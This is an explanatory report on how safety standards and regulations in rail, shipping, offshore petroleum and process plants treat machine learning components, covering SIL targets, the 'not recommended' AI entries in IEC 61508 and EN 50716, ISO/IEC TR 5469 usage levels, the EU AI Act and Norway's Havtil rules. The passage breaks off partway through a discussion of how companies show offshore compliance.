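# Safety requirements for machine learning in rail, maritime, oil and gas and process control

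## How safety requirements are written, and where machine learning enters

Railways, ships, offshore installations and process plants can kill people when they fail, so the engineers who build them work to written safety requirements. A safety requirement states what a system must do, or how dependable it must be, before it may enter service. The committees that wrote most of the requirements now in force assumed that a programmer had written each rule the software follows. In machine learning, a developer instead gives a training program a large set of examples, and the program adjusts numerical values until the software's output fits them. Train makers and plant operators have begun to use such software to detect obstacles or move valves.

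*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a chapter for engineering students in Norway, describes how protective systems ran on electromechanical relays until the 1980s, and how many specialists distrusted the programmable controllers that came next. They objected that software was less transparent than a wired relay, that its faults could stay hidden for long periods until an unusual condition triggered them, that people could change it too easily, and that nobody had agreed on how to develop it for critical uses. In 1998 the industry responded with IEC 61508, a standard that accepted software but restricted how people could write and check it. Most of the old objections apply almost unchanged to neural networks. The standard's restrictions may not work as well for them, because many of those restrictions rely on keeping a program simple enough for another engineer to verify in full.

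### Control, protection and monitoring

Suppose a reactor vessel in a chemical plant will burst above a certain pressure. The plant's ordinary control system, called the basic process control system, provides control by reading the pressure and adjusting the feed and cooling to keep it near a target. If the pressure still passes a fixed limit, a safety instrumented system provides protection by shutting the reactor down. This system has its own sensor, logic and valve, and rarely has to act. Another program provides monitoring by tracking how long the shutdown valve takes to close and warning maintenance staff when it slows. This program doesn't operate any equipment, and a person decides what to do about the warning.

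The shutdown is a safety function, meaning an action that brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, against a stated hazard. Lundteigen uses it to show how a requirement goes from a sentence to specific hardware. The requirement starts as a single line stating that the software shall trip (automatically shut down) the reactor on high pressure. The next document assigns the shutdown logic to a particular safety controller. A third names the pressure transmitter (PT-101), the card and channel where its signal arrives, and the valve (XV-101) that receives the command.

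In process plants, control and protection are separate by definition. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of the process-industry standard IEC 61511, defines the basic process control system as one that performs no safety instrumented function. The separation is less clear in railways, where signalling keeps trains apart by working continuously. Lundteigen counts a control function as a safety function when safety depends on it in this way. Collision avoidance on a ship is more like railway signalling than process protection, because the ship avoids collisions through ordinary steering.

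### Failures and the numbers attached to them

A random failure is a hardware failure that occurs at an unpredictable time, such as a transmitter's circuit board burning out. Engineers can count such failures across thousands of transmitters and calculate a rate. A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions return. If someone enters a pressure limit of 60 bar for a reactor vessel that bursts at 50, the controller will never protect it from bursting. Adding a second identical controller doesn't help, because it has the same limit.

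A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, makes mostly systematic errors. An obstacle detector that misses a person in dark clothing at dusk will tend to miss the next such person too, and so will its backup copy.

A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how dependable a safety function must be, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Each level has a numerical band, and the measure depends on how often the function has to act. For a function needed less than once a year, such as the reactor shutdown, it is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). Functions that act more often or continuously are measured by their rate of dangerous failures per hour. Rail engineers use the same hourly bands for the tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest rate at which a function may fail dangerously.

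| SIL | PFD (less than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous use); THR in rail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

For example, a reactor shutdown system with a PFD of 0.005, which is inside the SIL 2 band, fails on average once in 200 demands. If the pressure rises out of control once every two years, the vessel should exceed its pressure limit without a shutdown about once in 400 years.

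By the same arithmetic, a controller with no safety function of its own can still affect safety. Suppose the plant installs a learned controller that saves energy but lets the pressure run away twice a year. The shutdown system is unchanged, but the estimate is now one unprotected event in 100 years. Two demands a year also move the shutdown function from the PFD column to the hourly one, so its original target no longer applies.

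A rate of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour is one in about 114,000 years, and a rate of 10⁻⁸ is one in about 11,400 years. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the train maker Alstom, describes SIL 4 as allowing one failure every 100,000 years, which fits the strict end of the band. It gives the example of the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking (the logic that prevents conflicting routes) is SIL 4 and door management is SIL 3. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and run a system that meets it.

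The Alstom engineers also compare these rates with the 80 to 99% accuracy that developers typically aim for in AI models, and conclude that the models fall short. They are probably right, but the comparison is rough because accuracy is the share of inputs a model gets right, while THR is a rate per hour. To convert one into the other, an engineer would need to know how many images the system processes in an hour and whether an error on one image makes an error on the next more likely, as it does when the failure is systematic.

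A SIL requires more than meeting a numerical failure target because, as Lundteigen points out, neither PFD nor the hourly failure rate covers every type of failure. For systematic failures, the SIL serves as a measure of effort, with stricter rules on architecture, procedures, tools and code at higher levels. For example, IEC 61508 highly recommends systematic or automated checks for error-prone programming constructs at SIL 3 and 4, but makes no such recommendation at SIL 1 and 2. These checks are of little use on a trained network, because its code may be short and conventional while its behaviour depends on millions of learned parameters.

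### Who sets the rules

IEC 61508 underlies most of the other standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in seven parts, and anyone who claims compliance must follow the first four. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Manufacturers use it to obtain certificates for controllers and sensors, usually from an outside company such as TÜV or Exida. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting closed on 13 November 2026 on the first part of its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which includes a clarification on artificial intelligence in its scope. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

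European railways work to three related standards. EN 50126 sets out the process for managing safety over a system's life. EN 50716 covers software. It replaced EN 50128 in 2023, but many documents still cite the older number. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of IEC 61508. It covers industries including chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power generation, and mainly concerns the plant owners and engineering companies that assemble shutdown systems from parts that already meet IEC 61508. Anyone who develops safety software in an unrestricted programming language has to follow IEC 61508 instead, and that probably includes anyone who wants to put a trained network in a shutdown system. IEC gives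 precedence to national authorities' process safety regulations where they exist.

That last point matters most in oil and gas, where national regulators, such as the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, set the legal duties and operators turn to industry guidance for the detail. In Norway this guidance is GL 070, the industry association Offshore Norway's guideline on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 to petroleum installations.

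Maritime safety rules start with conventions that governments agree at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency. The main safety convention is SOLAS (Safety of Life at Sea). Each ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, enforces the conventions. Much of the engineering detail comes from classification societies such as DNV and ABS, which write construction rules and survey ships, often on a flag state's behalf. IMO auditors check the societies' rules for new bulk carriers and oil tankers, an arrangement that DNV's *IMO MSC 111* describes as the IMO's rules for class rules.

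### Training, inference and frozen models

During training, a program adjusts a learned component's parameters, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, to fit data. During inference, the component takes a new input and produces an output. For example, it may take a camera image and estimate that a person is standing 60 metres ahead.

A developer can end training before the component enters service. The parameters of this frozen model no longer change, so the operator will run the same model that the assessor tested. Other components keep learning in service. For example, a controller might keep adjusting itself as a catalyst ages, so the controller running the unit in June would differ from the one the assessor examined in January.

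Freezing a model has its own drawback, because the conditions around it keep changing. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues discuss this as data drift, a significant change in the incoming data compared with the training data. They think engineers can detect drift well enough, but if the model needs retraining, someone must also revise its operating domain. This is the stated set of conditions under which developers designed and tested the model (ship rules use the term operational envelope). The Alstom engineers describe revising it as slow and costly.

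### Requirement patterns and verdicts

Anyone who reads the standards of several industries side by side keeps meeting the same demands. A requirement pattern is a form of safety requirement that recurs across standards and sectors, such as "protection shall be independent of control". Seven of them matter for learned components:

- Complete specification: engineers write down everything the function must do and trace each statement to code and to a test.
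- Failure-rate target: the function must reach a stated SIL, THR or PFD.
- Equivalence: a new system must be at least as safe as the ship or train it replaces.
- Independent protection: a fault in the control system must not disable the system that guards against it.
- Safe state and limits of operation: the system has a condition to retreat to, and stated limits that tell it when.
- Human supervision: a competent person watches the system and can step in.
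- Controlled change: nobody alters the system without an assessment and a record.

Each pattern gets one of three verdicts. "Kept as written" means that the requirement and the usual way of proving compliance both still work. "Kept with new evidence" means that the requirement stands, but the usual proof, such as a code review, no longer shows compliance, so engineers need other evidence. "Rewritten" means that a learned component cannot meet the requirement as worded, or could meet it and still be unsafe. The verdict depends largely on where the component is used. A rule requiring source code review adds little burden if the learned component only advises staff, but it could rule out a learned obstacle detector altogether.

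### Four cases, and what is in use

The first running example is obstacle detection on a driverless train. Driverless trains do not always need machine learning. Nuremberg has run two metro lines without drivers since 2008, and according to Fraunhofer, sensors in the track bed there make a train brake if someone has fallen onto the line. Nobody can fit such sensors along a whole open railway, so a driverless train on a main line has to detect obstacles from on board.

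Lefebvre Renard and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the rail industry applies AI only to functions that are not safety-critical, because of its strict standards and regulations. They give obstacle detection as an example of a use that remains closed to AI. German practice supports this. Deutsche Bahn has fitted radar, lidar (laser ranging) and cameras to a Stuttgart commuter train. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) reports that a qualified driver drives the train while the detection system runs passively in the background.

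Trials have gone further than that. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* covers a demonstration in the same research project, in which a train left its depot with no driver and reacted to obstacles on the way to its first station. GoA4 (grade of automation 4) means fully unattended running. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) documents another set of trials, in which a train parking itself consistently stopped at least 15 metres short of obstacles. When its perception system failed, the train braked and stayed put until the system recovered. Railway Technology reports plans to test AI obstacle detection in daily service on Berlin's S-Bahn, with vehicle testing and validation due in 2028.

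China is the exception. *Deep Learning-Based Train Obstacle Detection Technology* (2025), from Beijing Jiaotong University, reports that some Chinese metros have already deployed deep-learning detectors. The detector tested in the paper, the Intelligent Train Eye, combines cameras, lidar and radar and serves as a fallback when the signalling fails. Without it, protection drops from SIL 4 to nothing, and trains must stop or run at under 25 km/h. The paper credits the device with SIL 2 protection, enough to keep trains running about three minutes apart. It also reports that the device passed most but not all of the tests, and that its ability to replace a driver still needs extensive validation.

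*TIDS (Intelligent Obstacle Detection System)*, a vendor profile from Traffic Control Technology, lists a SIL 2 certificate from 2019 and a SIL 4 certificate from 2021. However, it lists the next generation, "based on AI", as still in field test, so the certificates may not cover a learned component. Even a sound SIL 2 claim for a whole device is weaker than the same claim for the network inside it, because the radar and lidar may do much of the obstacle detection. The Alstom statement therefore looks accurate for European main lines but too broad for the world's metros.

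The second case is collision avoidance on a ship, in which a learned component identifies other vessels in camera and radar data, and software proposes or carries out a change of course. In the nearest maritime counterpart to the Alstom statement, *MASS Momentum* (2026), Kei, vice president for technology at ABS, sees attention moving away from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones that still rely on people, on board or ashore. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports the IMO's assessment that fully crewless or remotely operated ships are still few, though a growing number are passing tests.

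In May, IMO (2026) announced the adoption of a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, the MASS Code. The code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships from 1 July 2026. DNV expects no mandatory version before 2032. A human master remains responsible and must be able to intervene, even from shore. The code is technology-neutral, so it covers both hand-written navigation programs and trained networks.

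Process plants have gone furthest in giving a learned component direct control of equipment, and the third case is one such controller. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, makes high-purity butadiene for synthetic rubber by continuous distillation. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, explains that the process is difficult to control because changes in temperature, feed composition and heat can all affect product quality and energy costs. Yokogawa trained the controller with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and shifts towards the actions that score well. The controller ran the distillation column for almost a year in a field test before ENEOS formally adopted it (Yokogawa, 2023). A later Yokogawa account, *"A world's first" is now routine*,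 reports that it is still in everyday use.

A larger installation followed at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes several coordinated learned controllers that directly run acid gas removal, the step that strips corrosive gases out of natural gas. Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) reports first results of 10 to 15% less amine (the solvent) and steam, about 5% less power, and far fewer manual interventions by operators. Those figures concern cost and stability, and Yokogawa presents the system as control and optimisation. For protection, however, Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting artificial intelligence at all, which is about as direct as the Alstom statement on rail.

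The fourth case is condition monitoring that advises staff. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite neural networks that predict faults in track circuits, which detect trains, and in point machines, which move the rails at a junction. They also mention production-grade software that finds wheel defects in photographs. In process plants, Lundteigen sees a trend towards using condition monitoring as widely as possible.

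None of this software performs a safety function, but its output can affect one. In Lundteigen's account of plant practice, faults found by condition monitoring go into the maintenance records, along with those found in tests and by chance. Engineers use these records to recalculate each function's PFD, and if the result is better than the target, they may test the equipment less often. A learned monitor that misses slow valves could make XV-101 seem more reliable than it is, and the plant might then wait longer between the tests that would have caught the problem.

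## Standards and laws that name artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 and the European rail software standard both list the techniques a developer should use at each SIL, and both lists have an entry on artificial intelligence. The lists follow the requirement pattern "use only techniques recommended for this SIL". Unlike the seven patterns above, this one mainly governs how people build the software, not what the finished system must do. It also applies first, so if an assessor rejects the technique, the failure rate and the safe state are never discussed.

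### How technique tables work

The standards set out the extra effort needed at higher SILs in technique tables, which have a row for each technique and a column for each SIL. *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716 from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, has tables for architecture, coding, testing and maintenance, among others. These tables have an extra column for Basic Integrity, the grade for functions that affect safety too little to need SIL 1.

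Each cell holds one of five marks. M means mandatory. HR means highly recommended, and a developer who leaves out an HR technique must record why and what replaces it. R is a weaker recommendation, and a dash means the committee took no position. NR means "positively Not Recommended", and a developer who uses an NR technique must record the reasons in the software quality assurance plan or in a document the plan refers to.

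For the software architecture of a SIL 2 function on a train, CENELEC approves a combination of defensive programming (code that checks for impossible values), fully defined interfaces, a structured design method and one further technique, such as fault detection. If the supplier uses this combination, the assessor has to accept the choice and checks only that the supplier applied it correctly. The assessor may also accept another set of techniques if the supplier justifies it, but doesn't have to.

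A supplier can use a technique marked NR (not recommended) if it gives written reasons that the assessor, who must be independent of the project, accepts. For some techniques the supplier could probably do this. For example, backward recovery, in which software returns to an earlier saved state after a fault, is NR in rail from SIL 1 to SIL 4, but a supplier could list the saved states and test the return to each one. A neural network is harder to justify because engineers haven't agreed on what the written reasons should contain, and few assessors have seen such an argument before. In practice many assessors will refuse it, and engineers then describe the NR entry as a prohibition.

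The two standards differ in their wording and in the SIL at which the restriction starts:

| Standard and entry | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508-3 (2010), Table A.2: "artificial intelligence, fault correction" | no such grade | – | NR | NR | NR |
| EN 50716 (2023), Table A.3, line 13: "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" | – | NR | NR | NR | NR |

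### Two readings of IEC 61508

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the IEC entry as a recommendation against AI at any level above SIL 1. The summary omits the words "fault correction", which are the subject of the disagreement over the entry.

On the broad reading, the entry covers any learned function. Lundteigen, who holds this view, supports it with a table elsewhere in the standard that lists properties safety software should have. She picks out four that are difficult to achieve with AI. The specification should be correct, but training data specify the behaviour only implicitly. The software should be free from design faults, but reviewers cannot check this by reading the code of a trained system. It should also be simple enough for someone to verify fully, and it should behave predictably each time the plant calls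 on it. Her argument doesn't depend on what "fault correction" means, because these properties would be hard to demonstrate for a trained network even if the committee had never mentioned AI.

The narrow reading relies on the other entries in Table A.2, which covers software architecture. Many of them are techniques for dealing with faults while the program is running, and the 2000 edition of IEC's part 7 describes several. Error detecting codes find corrupted data. A recovery block runs a second version of a routine when the result of the first fails a check. Failure assertion programming tests conditions before and after a group of instructions and reports an error if they don't hold. AI fault correction fits this group, since part 7 describes it as software that forecasts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that could be taken directly from the specification. That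 sounds like a 1980s expert system, not a neural network trained on images.

Two examples show where the broad and narrow readings differ. Suppose a plant trains a network to estimate reactor pressure from other measurements, and the shutdown logic uses the estimate whenever transmitter PT-101 fails. Both readings cover this network because it corrects a fault at run time. An obstacle detector that looks for people in camera images corrects no faults, so only the broad reading covers it. Under the narrow reading, the table has no entry for the detector.

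The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it gives the developer limited help, because a technique missing from the table is not a recommended technique. The developer still has to show that the detector has the properties on Lundteigen's list and find substitutes for the highly recommended techniques that don't work on a trained network. Under either reading, the project needs a written justification, which an assessor can reject.

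### The rail entry and its draft amendment

This argument cannot be made under EN 50716, because line 13 explicitly names machine learning. EN 50716 is also stricter at SIL 1, where it rates a learned function on a European railway as not recommended (NR), while IEC 61508 makes no recommendation for or against one. The Intelligent Train Eye, a Chinese detector that its developers say provides SIL 2 protection, would need recorded reasons for using a neural network before a European assessor could accept it under EN 50716.

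The dash at Basic Integrity means that a supplier can use a neural network for condition monitoring, such as predicting faults in point machines, without writing a special justification. CENELEC requires an assessor only from SIL 1 up. If the monitor has no effect on safety, an ordinary software quality process is enough.

Some readers were unsure whether line 13 also stopped programmers from using AI to write or test railway software. In April 2026 the responsible CENELEC committee circulated a draft amendment, A1, to answer this. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a catalogue page that reproduces text from the draft, describes the amendment as clarification and guidance that leaves the technical requirements unchanged.

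The main clarification, a short addition to the rules on architecture, limits the techniques in Table A.3 to run-time functions, which the software performs while the railway is operating. The table does not apply directly to support tools or to the production of source code or application data (the track layouts and similar settings that configure a general program for one site). Under a new note, AI can form part of any of the standard's three classes of tool. T1 tools, such as text editors, cannot put errors into the finished program. T2 tools, such as test software, can fail to reveal an error. T3 tools, such as compilers, can put errors into the program because their output becomes part of it.

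Under the draft, a language model may help to write the code of a SIL 4 interlocking, but a small neural network inside the same interlocking is NR. The difference is that people can review the code a language model writes, trace it to a requirement and run the usual tests on it, whereas nobody can do this with the parameters of a large network. Permission to use a language model has conditions, one of which is that developers consider how they will record the versions of AI tools that change over time.

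A supplier probably couldn't use the exemption for application data by calling the trained parameters "data" and the program that runs them an ordinary, fully reviewed engine. The draft's guidance treats trained software as part of the overall software, which has to reach the integrity level of the function it performs. It also requires the model's program code and the training algorithm to be developed conventionally to the relevant SIL. These steps are necessary, but they leave the learned behaviour unproven.

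The committee did not relax line 13 because it thought it could not justify less restrictive provisions without a mature, widely accepted standard for verifying AI in safety-critical fields that EN 50716 could refer to. Work on such standards is at an early stage. In its guidance, the committee also lists four challenges, from incomplete training data to adversarial attacks, that it isn't confident present or emerging techniques can solve.

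CENELEC's members had until 26 June 2026 to comment. iTeh Standards gives April 2027 as the publication date, but the text remains a draft until CENELEC approves it. The outcome of the enquiry matters little for a learned obstacle detector, because the draft would not change any of the marks in line 13. It matters more to programmers who already use AI tools and want to know that an assessor will not object.

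### Sorting AI by its role

Neither table distinguishes between a network that stops a train by itself and a network that is one of several checks on a sensor. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, is an attempt to make that distinction. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A technical report is guidance, so TR 5469 doesn't override line 13 or Table A.2.

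Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an identical edition of the report, sets out the full scheme. It gives each use of AI a usage level:

- A1: the AI is part of a safety-related system and can make automated decisions.
- A2: the AI is part of such a system but cannot make automated decisions, as with some diagnostics.
- B1: people use the AI only during development, and the function they develop with it can make automated decisions.
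- B2: people use the AI only during development, and the function cannot make automated decisions.
- C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D: the AI is outside the safety function, and segregation keeps it from having any effect.

The example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as the learned controller did by letting reactor pressure rise out of control twice a year.

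The four running cases fall roughly into the following levels. The report doesn't classify these systems itself, and a different design could change the level of any of them.

| Case | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection on a driverless train | A1 | The detector's output makes the train brake |
| Collision avoidance on a ship | A1 or A2 | A1 if the software changes course; A2 if it only proposes a course to an officer |
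| Learned controller on a process unit | C | It changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
| Condition monitoring that advises staff | C or D | C if its findings help to set test intervals; D if they cannot affect a safety function |

The report also assigns each AI technology to one of three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Those standards only partly cover class II technology, but developers can identify extra methods to fill the gap. For class III technology, no known methods fill the gap.

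One system can contain components of different classes. The program libraries that execute a neural network are ordinary code and belong in class I, while the deep network itself is more likely to be in class II or III. Under the report, engineers can treat a learned model as class I if they can extract, understand and verify its learned parameters. A formula with three learned coefficients that predicts how fast valve XV-101 should close might qualify.

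The level and the class together determine what the developer has to do. Existing standards are enough for class I technology and for anything at level D. For class II at the other levels, the developer has to assemble suitable requirements from existing safety concepts and additional measures, such as further testing or a supervising function. According to the report, no adequate set of requirements is known for class III at those levels.

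The scheme also restricts the AI's learning to the development phase at every level except D. A process controller that keeps adjusting itself as a catalyst ages therefore cannot qualify at level C if it also affects how often the shutdown system has to act, although a model frozen after development can.

Class II is hard to tell from class III. For a learned obstacle detector, the choice depends on whether extra methods can reduce the risk enough, which is what the supplier and the assessor disagree about. TR 5469 organises that argument but doesn't settle it. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers may verify and validate machine-learned subsystems in safety-critical uses.

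### The standards now in preparation

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is being developed as a successor to TR 5469. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as a guide for people who build AI into safety functions. It keeps the earlier report's three uses of AI and adds verification to the tasks AI tools may support. It applies to all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. The working group includes members of ISO and IEC's joint AI committee and of the IEC committee for functional safety. This should help, because experts in neural networks and experts in shutdown systems have mostly written separate documents.

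The series was not ready for use on 11 April 2026, when comments closed on the committee draft of its third part, a collection of worked examples. This is the latest step shown in the part's project entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. A committee draft comes before the final vote, and its text can still change. The examples may be the most useful part of the series for assessors, who now have few finished cases to compare a new one with.

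The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to publication. Its clarification on artificial intelligence is in the scope of part 1, but the entry on AI fault correction is in part 3, so the clarification alone does not settle which of the two readings is correct. Developers and assessors still work from the 2010 table until a new part 3 replaces it.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike the technique tables, the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies AI systems mainly by their use and places duties on the providers of those it calls high-risk. These providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. None of these duties refers to a SIL or a failure rate, and none rules out neural networks.

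*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) argues that the Act could bring AI into an industry where IEC 61508 had kept it out, with benefits for clean energy among other things. The version that the EU adopted in 2024 doesn't do this directly. A company that complies with the Act still has to satisfy the functional safety standards that its customers and regulators apply.

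Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval under EU law. Trains and marine equipment are such products, but the Act largely leaves them to their own legislation, the rail interoperability directive (2016/797) and the marine equipment directive (2014/90). The maker of a learned obstacle detector for a main-line train therefore doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules under those directives.

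For rail, this route leads back to line 13. CENELEC prepared the draft amendment to EN 50716 under a request from the Commission, and iTeh Standards links the standard to the rail directive. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the directive's essential requirements. A manufacturer who uses a trained network in a SIL 2 function would have to rely on the recorded justification. The rail directive excludes metros, so a learned detector on a metro may fall outside the high-risk category.

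A system can also be high-risk because its use appears on a list in the Act. The entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory text describes such components as protecting people or the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. A learned system that protects a gas supply network from overpressure would probably qualify. Being dangerous does not put a chemical plant on the list, so a controller like the one at ENEOS would probably not qualify even if the plant were in Europe.

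The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties in the 2024 text. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For trains and marine equipment, the later date matters less than the Commission's timetable for new sector rules.

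### Whether to keep the restriction

The best reason to keep the restriction is that nobody has agreed on what would replace it. The rail committee said so when it left line 13 unchanged. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, likewise finds no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI, and recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is high. Without either a restriction or an accepted method, an assessor judging a learned braking function would rely largely on the supplier's claims.

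The restriction also leaves room for several uses of machine learning. Yokogawa's controllers run at ENEOS and Fadhili without performing a safety function, condition monitoring can stay at Basic Integrity or below, and the draft amendment confirms that programmers may use AI tools. Developers with a good case for a learned safety function can still present it. IET expects them to do so through alternative safety arguments, which use other methods to show that a system meets the principles of the existing standards.

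This reasoning is weakest for the obstacle detector. Technique tables steer developers from a risky technique to a safer one that does the same job, but no technique in Table A.3 can recognise a person on an open railway line. According to the draft amendment itself, the value of machine learning lies in applications whose requirements nobody can fully specify with truth tables and similar logic. A railway that rejects the learned detector will usually have to keep a driver in the cab. That may well be the right decision, but it depends on how the detector compares with the driver, and technique tables contain no information about drivers.

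Line 13 is also a poor measure of the risk. It rates a formula with three learned coefficients the same as a network with millions, although engineers can check the formula by hand. And it doesn't apply to a learned controller outside the safety function, even one that quadruples the rate of unprotected events.

The rule "use only techniques recommended for this SIL" should therefore be rewritten. The new rule should be based on what the learned component does and whether accepted evidence exists for that role, much like the levels and classes in TR 5469. Class III technology would stay out of safety functions, while Class II technology could be used in them with a published set of evidence, which might include statistical tests like those the rail safety specialists Braband and Schäbe have proposed. The rule would also cover, for the first time, controllers that change the demand on a safety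 system. The present NR entries should stay in force until a standard such as TS 22440 sets out that evidence in a form assessors can apply.

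## Petroleum rules that set performance and leave the technology open

Norway's offshore safety regulations set the performance a company must achieve and let the company choose how to achieve it. They have no technique tables and no entry on artificial intelligence. On 21 May 2025 the regulator, Havtil (the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority), sent operators, rig owners and onshore plants a letter titled *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)*. It lists existing rules with examples of how each may apply to AI. Havtil holds that the rules are technology-neutral and therefore already cover AI.

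Havtil's guidelines to the regulations limit companies' freedom to choose technology by naming industry standards. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a report that DNV wrote for Havtil, explains that a company following a named standard can normally assume that it meets the regulation. A company that does something else has to document that its solution is at least as good. For safety functions such as emergency shutdown, Havtil refers to IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, so the technique table applies here too. The freedom to choose technology therefore matters most for ordinary control systems, advisory software and condition monitoring, where standards are looser or scarce.

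### How Havtil applies its rules to AI

Section 11 of the Framework Regulations requires a company to choose the solutions that give the best results for safety, unless their cost is significantly disproportionate to the risk they remove. If the company knows too little about how a solution will affect safety, it must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. Havtil takes the section to mean that companies should make AI less likely to contribute to an accident and keep reducing its risks throughout the system's life.

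Section 5 of the Management Regulations covers barriers, the measures that prevent an accident or limit its harm. A barrier can be equipment, such as a gas detector, or a task, such as an operator pressing a stop button. Companies must set verifiable performance requirements for barriers, including reliability and robustness, and keep barriers sufficiently independent where they need more than one. Havtil applies the same requirements when AI is part of a barrier. A machine learning system that detects gas leaks in camera images would have to be as reliable as any other detector in its place, and shutdown systems would still have to work independently of other systems.

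Under Section 9 of the Facilities Regulations, a company must write criteria for developing, testing and using new technology, and base them on the conditions in which the technology will work. The company must then qualify the technology, which means showing through analysis and tests that it can meet the applicable requirements. For AI, Havtil wants the tests to cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation, and to include the people who will use the system.

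Bergh's presentation to other offshore regulators, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, gives an example of a fault that such tests should catch. An AI system monitors a well for kicks, which are inflows of fluid from the rock that can lead to a blowout, and carries out a series of commands when it detects one. If its training data contain too few unusual cases, it may not recognise a particular combination of readings as a kick, and tests on ordinary drilling days would not reveal the problem.

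Section 16 of the Management Regulations requires companies to use recognised and suitable models, methods and data in their safety analyses, and to state the purpose and limits of each analysis. Havtil applies this to analyses that an AI system produces. If a plant uses a machine-learning monitor to judge whether shutdown valve XV-101 still closes fast enough, the staff who read its results need to know which valves and operating conditions the training data covered.

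Section 23 of the Framework Regulations covers documentation. Havtil expects companies to hold records of an AI system's data, training, testing and validation, even when they buy the system from a supplier. Havtil wrote in the letter that companies "shall" make these records available to supervisors, but used "should" in the version on its website. The change probably has no legal effect, because section 23 itself uses "shall".

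The letter also applies existing rules on operator displays, training and maintenance programmes to AI.

### From applicable rules to sufficient rules

Havtil claims only that its rules apply to AI, and it plans to consider updates and references to new standards. To conclude that the rules are enough to keep AI safe offshore, one has to accept three premises:

1. The duties are technology-neutral, so they cover learned components.
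2. Companies can show that a learned component meets them.
3. Supervisors can check what the companies show.

Premise 1 is true. Section 9, for example, applies in the same way whether a programmer wrote the software or a training program produced it. In support of the premise, Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), three Havtil specialists writing for the European safety conference ESREL, cite a 2013 evaluation known as the Engen report. It concluded that the Norwegian system had stayed robust through major technological change. The report recommended keeping regulations that mainly state functions and are linked to industry standards.

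At the end of 2024, Markussen and colleagues found no standard or guideline written specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. The Engen report's favourable judgement therefore applies only partly to AI, because it concerned rules and industry standards working together.

### Whether companies can show compliance

Havtil's guidelines refer companies with new technology to DNV-RP-A203, a qualification procedure published by DNV. Markussen and colleagues, who work for DNV, consider it insufficient for AI because it was written for physical components and gives little guidance on software. A company that tests only the new component may also miss changes that the rest of the installation needs. For example, if a learned drilling controller makes problems harder for the driller to notice, a safety function that the driller used to start by hand may have to start automatically,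 which requires new sensors and logic.

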